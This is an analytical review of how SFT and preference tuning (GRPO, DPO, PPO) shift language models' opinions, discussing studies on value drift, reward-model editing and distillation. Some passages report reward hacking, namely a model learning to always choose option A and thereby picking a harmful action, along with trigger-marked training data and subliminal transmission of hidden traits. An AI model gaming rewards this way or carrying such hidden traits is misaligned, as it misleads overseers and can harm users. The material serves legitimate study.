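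If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, all eight answers in a GRPO group will be identical about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), leaving no difference to learn from. The chance of an identical group falls to 43% if the model gives the same answer 90% of the time, and to below 1% if it is evenly split between two answers.

GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight differs from the rest and earns the higher reward, its advantage is about 2.6, while the other seven each get −0.4. But averaged over all groups, the push is about 18 times weaker when the model gives one answer 99% of the time than when it is evenly divided.

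Long answers to the same prompt are never worded identically, so they receive different scores even when they all take the same stance. If all eight essays in a group favour immigration, GRPO trains the model towards the higher-scoring ones, but the scores don't show how an essay opposing immigration would compare.

Training can also fall far short of the theoretical optimum when the best answer is rare. Suppose the reference model gives one answer to a prompt 0.01% of the time, and the reward for that answer is 1 higher than for all the others, which score the same. With β at 0.1, the optimal model would give this answer 69% of the time. But if training samples 1,000 answers to the prompt before the probabilities change, there is a 90% chance that the rare answer never appears and its reward has no effect.

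*Behavioral Canaries* aimed to use GRPO to teach a model an unusual pattern of characters. According to the paper, the algorithm can't discover that a pattern earns more reward if the model never produces it, so the study added a strongly worded instruction to the prompt to get the model to produce the pattern during early training.

Tuning can also reduce the variation in answers that it depends on. Tomihari tuned Pythia 2.8B with GRPO and tracked the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy fell throughout training, and the model's answers became more alike in meaning and style. If a model starts out giving an opinion in 90% of its answers, those answers could become too uniform to change before the reward has much effect on the opinion.

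### DPO learns from fixed pairs

DPO avoids the sampling problem because its pairs already contain two different answers. At the start of training, the tuned and reference models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair gets the same weight in the loss. A pair whose preferred answer is an essay against immigration gets this weight even if the model would almost never write such an essay. DPO can therefore train against a firm opinion from the first update, whereas GRPO might first sample many uninformative groups.

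DPO also gives no direct update to questions outside the preference data. Each update moves the parameters along the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer's. Its effect on the flag question depends on how similar this difference is to the gradient of the log-probability of each country's name.

Training on fixed pairs causes a different problem, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an answer the model already considers unlikely can raise the probability of its most likely answer and lower that of the others. They use this effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred answers in the pairs less likely.

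Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and one update pushes down only the last. With a step size of 1, the update lowers that answer's raw score by 0.99 and raises the other two by their probabilities, 0.70 and 0.29. The new probabilities are about 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The second answer loses about a quarter of its probability although nobody rejected it. If preference pairs about immigration or religion contain rejected answers that the model would rarely write, DPO could strengthen the model's existing opinion even if no judge endorsed it.

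### How much of a rewarded preference reached the tuned model

*Behavioral Canaries* is one of the few studies to measure a preference in both a reward model and the language model tuned with it. Its purpose was to detect whether a company trains on its users' documents. The researchers put a marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, biased the feedback to favor answers with an unusual pattern, such as a string of capital letters. These altered examples made up 1% of the data. They trained reward models on the feedback, used them to tune small Gemma and Qwen models, then tested the models on new documents.

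The reward models learned the preference. If the document contained the marker, they scored an answer with the pattern higher by an average of 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a dataset of meeting summaries. In the tuned models, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. The paper's figure of 17–23% is the increase in log-probability divided by the increase in reward score for each dataset.

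But the two quantities are on different scales, since the first is a difference in reward scores and the second is a difference in log-probabilities. Doubling both β and all the reward scores would leave the theoretical optimum unchanged but halve the ratio. The ratio is therefore not the fraction of a preference that transfers, and it can't be used to predict how much of a reward model's opinion about countries, or about freedom and love, would transfer.

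In the tuned models, an increase of 0.08 in log-probability makes the pattern 8% more likely than it was, and an increase of 0.12 makes it 13% more likely. For a very rare string of characters, these increases are far too small for a user to notice.

A better comparison is with the optimum, where a reward difference of 0.48 corresponds to a log-probability difference of 0.48/β. The default penalty weights β were 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, which would give differences of 12 and 48. These figures are rough because they compare two prompts, whose normalising constants Z may differ, and because GRPO also rescales rewards. Still, the shift of 0.08 is far smaller than either. *Behavioral Canaries* describes the loss as consistent with a KL penalty, but such a weak penalty would have allowed a far larger shift. The short training, a single pass over the data with few marked examples, seems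 a more plausible reason for the small shift.

The policy measurement also compares prompts with and without the marker under the tuned model, rather than comparing the tuned model with the reference model, so part of the difference could in principle predate tuning. That seems unlikely to matter much, because the score was close to zero when the researchers trained models without any altered examples.

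More importantly, the training data covered this preference. The marked documents and the rewarded pattern appeared in the data for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage, and only the test documents were new. If a preference that tuning rewarded directly had this weak an effect, a preference about a topic absent from the data is unlikely to emerge through the same process.

The effect was strong when altered examples made up 1% of the data, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%. If opinions behave similarly, a tuning set could include a few questions about countries without changing how the model ranks them. This would fit the Starling result even if the tuning data included some examples on the topic. However, opinions might need fewer examples than an arbitrary string, because the language model already has related opinions to build on.

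The effect also varied between runs. The researchers trained 100 models per dataset, half of them on data that included the marked documents. They correctly flagged 67% of those 50 models on one dataset and 60% on the other, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the other 50. A study with one reward model and one tuned model, like the comparison of Starling RM and Starling LM, could therefore miss a real effect of this size by chance.

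### Editing the reward model changes the tuned model

*BiasReducer* shows more directly that changing a reward model changes the language model tuned with it. It edits a reward model built on Mistral 7B that tends to favour long and flattering answers. The edit changes only the weights that turn the hidden representation into a score, reducing the influence of directions associated with traits such as length and flattery. *BiasReducer* then tunes Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. For each language model, both runs use the same prompts, starting model, KL penalty and training schedule.

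After 80 rounds of training, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' answers to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Reward model used in tuning | Needlessly long answers | Sycophantic answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | original | 70% | 11% | 318 |
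| Llama 3.2 3B | edited | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original reward model made both language models wordier, and the edit removed most or all of that effect. Only the reward weights differed between the two runs, so the edit most likely caused the differences in length. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because it depends on very few answers, and for Qwen the difference is between eight answers and four. The language models came from different families than the reward model, so a reward model can have this kind of influence without sharing a base with the language model.

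The test prompts were new, but the traits had already appeared in the training answers. Almost any prompt can receive a longer or shorter answer, so nearly every group of sampled answers gave GRPO a difference in length to learn from. The updates pushed length in a consistent direction, which lets small effects add up across prompts. Answers about cover letters and Python don't express a preference for Japan's flag in the same way, so training's side effects on that preference are more likely to cancel. An opinion could behave more like length if it depended on a general habit, such as agreeing with the user or declining to take sides, that the reward model can reward on almost every prompt.

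## Why preference tuning often leaves earlier opinions in place

A model may keep its opinions on a topic because the preference data doesn't cover it, but it can also keep them when the data does. Bhatia and colleagues drew 9,453 prompts on subjects such as immigration, abortion and religion from two widely used preference datasets. In their experiments, tuning on these datasets usually changed models' opinions on those subjects only a little. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers mostly taking the same stance, so that learning to choose between them teaches a model little about which stance to take.

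### SFT sets the stance early

Bhatia and colleagues first applied SFT to four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), training each on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains short tasks with answers, most of them written by another OpenAI model. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy the same 550 questions. GPT-4o labeled the stance of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labeled 25,000 of them and agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time.

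The researchers measured drift magnitude and drift time. Drift magnitude is the change in the share of answers that take a given stance. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before that share comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.25 means the share had almost reached its extreme a quarter of the way through training.

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved the first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have happened sooner. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. On abortion, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.73, and SFT on Alpaca raised it by 0.10.

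These stances resemble those in the data. Among the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of what the models learned from WildChat was therefore probably GPT-3.5's habit of declining to give an opinion.

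GPT-3.5 may have picked up that habit from OpenAI's preference tuning. If so, SFT on its answers passed on an effect of that tuning. The finding that SFT sets a model's opinions is therefore compatible with reward models having first shaped those opinions in the model that wrote the SFT answers.

It also need not conflict with Ryan and colleagues' finding that models' rankings of countries barely changed after pretraining. A model that has learned to answer "As an AI, I don't have opinions" counts as neutral when it writes freely, but it may still assign a higher probability to "Japan has the best flag" than to the same sentence about Brazil, as its base model did.

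### Little change from standard preference data, with exceptions

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In UltraFeedback, AI ratings of helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities determine the preferred answer. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin, γ.

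They concluded that this stage "induces minimal to no value drift". Their results for UltraFeedback, apparently for the Llama 3 3B model trained on WildChat, are less uniform than that. Each cell gives the change in the share of supportive, neutral and opposing answers, in that order:

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
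| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the abortion results, especially compared with the 0.73 rise in neutrality from SFT, but not the climate results. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both far more than sampling error would produce. SFT on WildChat had raised the same model's neutral share on climate by 0.25, so SimPO reversed nearly all of that increase.

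PPO and SimPO moved answers on immigration and climate towards support, while DPO moved them mostly towards opposition, even though all three methods used the same preference data. Neutral answers fell on every topic under all three. UltraFeedback's ratings reward following instructions, so they probably favour an answer that engages with the question over a refusal. When a model answers instead of refusing, its measured stance will change even if no judge preferred one side.

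With PPO, the reward model is another possible cause. It may score answers that support climate action higher because of a tendency inherited from the language model it was built on. PPO could then have reinforced that support whenever some sampled answers supported climate action more than others. Scoring supportive and opposing answers with that reward model would help check this.

### The value gap

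To explain the small shifts, Bhatia and colleagues measured how far the two answers in a preference pair differ in stance, which they call the value gap. For every test question, they retrieved similar examples from the preference datasets, had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposing, and calculated the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the preferred answer gets 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rejected one gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If one answer certainly supports and the other certainly opposes, the gap is √2, or about 1.41. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs had a very small gap, and the answers often differed only in style or tone.

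Preference methods learn from the differences between two answers, so they have little effect on an opinion when both answers express it similarly. Suppose a clear essay in favour of immigration is preferred to a rambling one that is also in favour. DPO's update subtracts the rejected essay's gradient from the preferred essay's, which cancels whatever the two gradients share because of the stance, and the model learns mainly to write clearly.

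The same cancellation occurs in reward model training, so pairs in which both answers take the same stance on immigration provide no evidence about which stance should score higher. But the reward model still has to score answers that take different stances, and it may do so according to opinions inherited from pretraining. A small value gap should therefore prevent opinion changes more reliably under DPO than under PPO.

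Distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show which stance was preferred. Suppose 95% of pairs about immigration have no gap, and the preferred answers in the other 5% are split evenly between the two sides. Training would then produce no net push on opinion. If the preferred answer in that 5% were always the supportive one, the pushes toward support would add up, but the chart of distances would look the same.

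### A test with opposed answers

If opinions don't change because the value gap is small, widening the gap should change them. Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of their 9,453 prompts, one as a strong supporter and one as a strong opponent. In the support condition, they always labeled the supportive answer as preferred, and in the oppose condition they swapped the labels. Since the text was identical in both conditions, a difference between the resulting models must come from the direction of the preference or from chance.

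According to the study's summary, PPO largely preserved the stances the model held after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO strongly amplified a stance that the SFT model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards one that it did not. SimPO had modest effects. When Llama 3 3B was fine-tuned on WildChat and then rewarded for supporting immigration, the share of supportive responses rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but did not rise with PPO.

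For the oppose condition, the paper's text reports that DPO changed support on the same topic by 0.46, which would mean that rewarding opposition made the model much more supportive. In the full results, +0.46 is the change in opposing answers and support fell by 0.06, so the figure in the text is evidently mislabeled.

The full results also complicate the summary. The table below gives the average change in the share of answers taking the rewarded stance, calculated over all 11 topics:

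| Starting model | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca model | support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca model | oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

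(The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B after Alpaca. At least one set must be a copying error, so the last two rows could belong to either model.)

Qwen after WildChat fits the account of DPO well, because rewarding support moved it about twice as far as rewarding opposition. Llama does not fit it. On abortion, DPO raised Llama's opposing share by 0.90 in one condition and its supportive share by 0.84 in the other. The neutral share fell by 0.85 and 0.86, so at least 86% of the SFT model's answers must have been neutral. After DPO, the model usually took the side that the labels favored.

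Bhatia and colleagues attribute the partial shifts to the DPO loss, whose gradient they describe as strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But that loss weights every pair equally at the start of tuning, however likely its answers are. A simpler explanation is that shares are a poor scale for comparing shifts. Suppose tuning raises the log-odds of a stance by 3 wherever it starts. A stance with a 50% share rises to 95%, one with 5% rises to 51%, and one with 1% rises to only 17%. The last stance appears to resist tuning, although its odds grew by the same factor as the others'.

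Some results also suggest problems with the stance labels. When DPO rewarded opposition to racism, the share of Llama's answers classified as opposing racism rose by 0.15, but the share classified as supporting it rose by 0.18. GPT-4o, which classified the answers, probably sometimes labeled support for measures against racism as support for racism.

### Why PPO moved one model and not another

PPO had almost no effect on the WildChat models, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. PPO changed stances more when they lowered the penalty's weight, so the penalty does limit the change. But it can't be the whole explanation. They report only one default penalty setting for their PPO runs, 0.05, yet when they rewarded opposition in an Alpaca model, PPO moved it by an average of 0.36, more than DPO did, and by 0.54 on economic policy.

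The two starting models write different kinds of answers. PPO can only reinforce answers the model produces, and the WildChat models mostly produce neutral ones. The reward model was trained on pairs of supportive and opposing essays, none of them neutral, so it had to extrapolate when scoring neutral answers, and those scores may have reflected stance only weakly. An Alpaca model takes sides more often, which gives PPO more answers of the kind the reward model was trained to rank. DPO avoids the problem because it trains directly on the essay pairs. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it.

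The learning rate also complicates the comparison between methods. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO has no reference model or KL penalty to limit how far a model moves, yet it moved the models much less than DPO did. Changing its margin γ made little difference. The low learning rate seems the most natural explanation, and it would apply to PPO as well. The experiment compares three typical recipes, and the methods might rank differently at equal learning rates.

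### The synthetic data covered every test topic

The test questions came from the same 11 topics as the synthetic prompts, so they count as covered in the terms used here, even if their exact wording was new. The study therefore adds a condition to the account of training updates: covering a topic changes opinions on it only if the data or the reward also favours one stance over another. Because the researchers trained on all 11 topics at once, their results can't show whether a strong preference about immigration and abortion would also change a model's views on a topic left out of the data. A simple extension would be to leave one topic out of the synthetic data and test it afterwards.

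The value gap may also explain the Starling result. Ryan and colleagues supposed that questions about countries never came up in preference tuning. Perhaps they did, but GPT-4 ranked the answers by how informative or well written they were, and the higher-ranked answers were no more favourable to France or Iran than the lower-ranked ones. Starling LM would then have kept its ranking of countries even though it had trained on the topic.

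### What β does in practice

Bhatia and colleagues varied the KL penalty's weight, β, which should be the simplest control over how far tuning can move an opinion. A smaller β allowed more drift with PPO, as expected, but they report that it led to less drift with DPO, "as the model adheres more closely to the reference policy".

That contradicts the usual theory, in which halving β doubles the shift at the optimum. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) accordingly treats a smaller β as a weaker constraint. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained with a length penalty at β of 0.05 and 0.01 ended up further from the reference model than models trained at 0.5. However, *SP^2DPO* (2026) agrees with Bhatia and colleagues, associating smaller values with "softer updates and tighter anchoring" to the reference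 model.

Both descriptions can be right for different ranges of β, according to Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Write Δ for the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope with respect to Δ has the size

β σ(−βΔ)

which is β/2 at the start of training, when Δ is zero. A smaller β therefore does two things. It raises the value of Δ that training is heading for, and it makes each step towards that value smaller. With few steps or a low learning rate, the model may never get far.

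Kruzhilov models this by supposing that training effectively stops once the slope falls below some threshold τ. Solving βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ

and no movement at all for smaller β. Take τ = 0.0006, close to the value that he fitted to his own runs. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a Δ of about 51. It rises to 275 at β = 0.01 and 424 at β = 0.002, then falls to zero by β = 0.0012. In his experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the divergence from the reference model followed the same pattern. It was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, and it hardly changed from zero when β was very small.

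This may explain what Bhatia and colleagues saw, but their default β was 0.1. That is far above the peak in Kruzhilov's runs, in the range where lowering β increases drift. Kruzhilov also used plain gradient descent for his main experiments. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can partly mask the effect, although he still found it with a version of Adam at very small β. So the explanation works only if Bhatia and colleagues used very low values of β or stopped training unusually early. Otherwise, their paper's sentence about DPO may have the direction reversed.

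The KL penalty coefficient β alone is a poor guide to how much tuning could have changed a model's opinions. Two DPO runs with the same β but different learning rates can diverge from the reference model by very different amounts. A study that reports no change in opinion should also report the measured KL divergence, so readers can tell whether tuning changed the model at all.

### Gemini after SFT alone

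Evidence from much larger models also suggests that SFT leaves little for later stages to change, at least on safety tests. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared these models with the production versions, which had been through the full training process, including reinforcement learning.

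The team measured how often the models chose wrongly in dilemmas about alignment, refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones, and cheated on a programming optimisation task. They also ran automatic checks on answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They were surprised to find the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar" across the tests.

They warn against extending the result to other model families and note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expect many of the problems flagged in the answers to user prompts to be false alarms. One reader of the post asked whether "SFT" included imitating the outputs of another model that had been given special instructions. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, or that the tests might miss the properties it affects.

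As with WildChat, SFT could reproduce the effects of an earlier model's reinforcement learning, in this case if an earlier, fully tuned Gemini wrote some of the example answers. The result is also only indirect evidence about opinions, because Google DeepMind did not set out to measure them. Two models could refuse harmful requests equally often and still disagree about which country has the best flag.

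*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that filtering examples with undesirable properties out of SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly at removing those properties from the model. A model can apparently acquire a trait in SFT, or keep one from pretraining, even when few SFT examples display it. If opinions behave the same way, the number of opinionated answers in a dataset may not predict the opinions of the model trained on it.

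### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

Murthy and colleagues tracked a different kind of value during preference tuning, the balance between being informative and being kind. They described situations such as a friend asking about a cake that the speaker would rate two stars out of five. The language model chose the speaker's reply from eight options, including "amazing" and "not terrible". The researchers then fitted a cognitive science model to these choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and how the speaker comes across.

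The experiments covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO). Each run had one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, then one pass of preference tuning. Most of the change in the models' weights came in the first quarter of preference tuning. Training on UltraFeedback increased the models' emphasis on information, and training on HH-RLHF increased their emphasis on kindness, as expected from what each dataset's judges looked for. But Qwen emphasized information more than Llama throughout, and training both on the same data did not make them alike.

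So preference tuning did shift these values, even though stories about disappointing cakes are presumably rare in either dataset. Judges can reward bluntness or kindness in nearly any answer, much as they can reward length, but they can reward a view on immigration only in answers about immigration.

The persistent difference between Qwen and Llama is limited evidence for the importance of pretraining, because it could come from later training. Both starting models were "Instruct" versions, which Alibaba and Meta had already put through their own post-training. The researchers also note that the shared SFT stage may have narrowed the original gap between the two models.

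One of their results suggests that the reward model may have an influence. The fitted model includes a number from 0 to 1 for how much a speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind. With PPO, all four combinations of starting model and dataset ended up near 0.7, whereas with DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same public reward model, ArmoRM, which plausibly explains why they converged. The convergence could also come from ArmoRM's own training on parts of both datasets, or from chance, since there were only four runs.

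### When reinforcement learning does change values

The clearest large changes come from training that rewards the value itself. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one end, using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. By default, the models then chose the trained side more often. This happened for both ends of all six dimensions, even when the model had leaned the other way before training. The change also appeared in free-form answers and in areas of life left out of training, although the questions there still involved a value that the training had rewarded.

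Dierking and colleagues' design made it much easier for reinforcement learning to work than it was in Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs, for two reasons. The options in every question represented opposite values, so the value gap was as wide as it could be. And because there were only two possible answers, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the expected reward exactly from each answer's probability. The less likely answer therefore contributed to every update, whereas in ordinary PPO it contributes only when the model happens to write it.

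As the usual theory predicts, models trained with a weaker regularisation penalty were also harder to steer back to the opposing view after the same number of steps, with both reinforcement learning and DPO. (The study's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

"Steering" here means telling the model to answer according to the other side's values. Before training, the models could follow such instructions well for either side. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, and they also lost the ability to recognise which option expressed the opposing value. Few of the failures were outright refusals. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but this ability faded later.

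When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the models only to recognise which answer matched which value, the models regained much of their lost ability to adopt the opposing view on request, and their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. Training can therefore change the opinion a model gives by default while leaving much of its earlier ability to express other views intact or easy to recover. A test that records only default answers would miss this.

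Dierking and colleagues also built a training method that directly rewards a model for its mix of opinions. The developer sets a target, for example that half of the answers to a question should favour each side. A language model judges which side each answer takes, and PPO-style updates move the mix towards the target while also raising the ordinary reward. In their experiments, the method increased the reward on one cultural dimension and brought the mix of stances on another closer to its target. So PPO-style training can shift stances when it optimises for them, which suggests that the drifts with UltraFeedback were small more because of its reward signal than because reinforcement learning cannot change opinions.

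## Training without opinion questions that still changes opinions

Training can change a model's opinions even when the data contain no opinion questions. Most known cases involve supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or data that researchers built for the purpose. Their implications for reward models therefore depend on how the training signal reached the model and whether it could do so in a similar way during ordinary preference tuning.

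### Students that picked up a teacher's leanings

Liu and colleagues tuned models on some survey questions and found that their answers to other survey questions shifted too. They also tested whether such a shift can pass from one model to another through training on unrelated tasks. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. The teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had already tuned on survey opinions, in pairs with opposite leanings. In one pair, one teacher's answers mostly matched those of Democrats and the other's mostly matched those of Republicans. Other pairs differed in the education or religion of the people whose answers they matched.

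Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three test sets: WinoGrande (choosing which of two words completes a sentence), MMLU (exam questions) or GSM8K (school maths problems). Three small base models then learned to reproduce the answers. Each answer was a single number or letter for WinoGrande and MMLU, and a worked solution for GSM8K.

To measure transfer, Liu and colleagues compared students whose teachers had opposite leanings. They counted the answers that matched either group's majority view and calculated the share that sided with the first group. The table gives the average difference in this share, in percentage points:

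| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

None of the survey questions appeared in the students' training, so both columns count as uncovered for the students. The students took on only 2% to 13% of the difference between their teachers, and a gap of 3.8 points is about four answers in a hundred. But the average gap was positive for every student model, test set, demographic attribute and teacher tuning method, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

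Part of what the students learned may have been a preference for certain option numbers rather than an opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options for models tuned on opinions, the measured leaning usually reversed too, which suggests that these models had partly learned such a preference. The teachers' WinoGrande answers also support this explanation. Option 1 was correct 51% of the time, but the teachers chose it from 13% to 95% of the time, and two teachers in a pair differed by up to 65 percentage points. A student that copied this habit would seem to lean towards one group in any survey with numbered options.

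Liu and colleagues reply that transfer also occurred through MMLU answers, which are letters that the teachers chose about equally often, and through worked solutions for GSM8K. So the students can't have picked up the trait only by copying option numbers. The trait itself could still have been partly a preference for high or low numbers. Reversing the survey options for the students would help settle this.

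In these cases, the student's opinions change because SFT trains it to imitate a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has no teacher's text to imitate. DPO is closer to imitation if one model wrote most of the preferred answers and another wrote most of the rejected ones, because it then trains the student to write more like the model whose answers judges preferred.

### A rewarded habit of choosing option A

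A reward can also teach a model to choose answers by their position. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and tuned ten language models on them with GRPO. In the biased version of the data, the correct answer was always option A. The reward went only to correct answers, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

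Several models learned to choose A. After biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 99% of test problems with shuffled answers, and its accuracy was 26%, about chance. After training on the same problems with shuffled answers, it chose A on 33% and its accuracy was 67%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't learn the shortcut. Other models reached the right answer in their reasoning but then chose a wrong option. Qwen2.5 3B did this on 66% of problems, according to a GPT-4.1-mini judge.

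The habit of choosing A spread to questions unrelated to maths. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues also had it choose between a harmful action and honest work. It chose harm in 84% of samples when harm was option A and in none when harm was option B. The harm test used only one prompt and the MMLU test only 50 questions, but differences this large can be detected with few questions. After a further 200 training steps with shuffled answers, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

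The model had learned a habit that earned a reward on every training prompt, so the updates pushed in one direction and added up, as they did for answer length in the *BiasReducer* experiment. A survey with a fixed option order would have wrongly recorded this habit as a broad change of opinion.

Ordinary preference tuning can change opinions in the same way, through any trait that almost every answer can display, such as agreement with the user. Mishra and colleagues used an automatic check for the reward, but GRPO treats a score the same way whether it comes from a check or a reward model. If tuning made a model more agreeable, though, the direction its answers moved would depend on how each question was worded, not on which opinion the reward model scores higher.

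### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect. They found similar shifts for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote Python code instead of numbers.

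The numbers affected the student only when it and the teacher started from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. Numbers from one GPT model generally did not affect another, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. The numbers also had no effect when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of training on them, so a clue hidden in them does not by itself explain the effect of training.

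Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this should happen in any neural network. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and a small training step changes the teacher's by Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that gives how fast each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step towards matching them changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

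η Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the input was, unless the product happens to be zero. If the teacher's step made it fonder of owls, imitating its numbers should do the same to the student. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. This is the shared-parameter effect again, with the teacher's whole parameter change in place of a single rewarded answer.

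Later experiments mostly support the claim that teacher and student need a common base. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that had learned the skill. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, no better than its base model's 9.8%. Liu and colleagues' OLMo students seem to be an exception, since they shared no base with their Llama teachers but still showed gaps at least as large as any other student's. Their transfer probably had another cause, such as habits in choosing answer options or faint clues in the worked solutions.

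The effect also depends heavily on how researchers train and test the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), not with full fine-tuning. It was strongest at intermediate ranks (the rank sets how many directions an update can take). It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one set of runs, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13% when the prompt was empty. Its rate before training was 9%.

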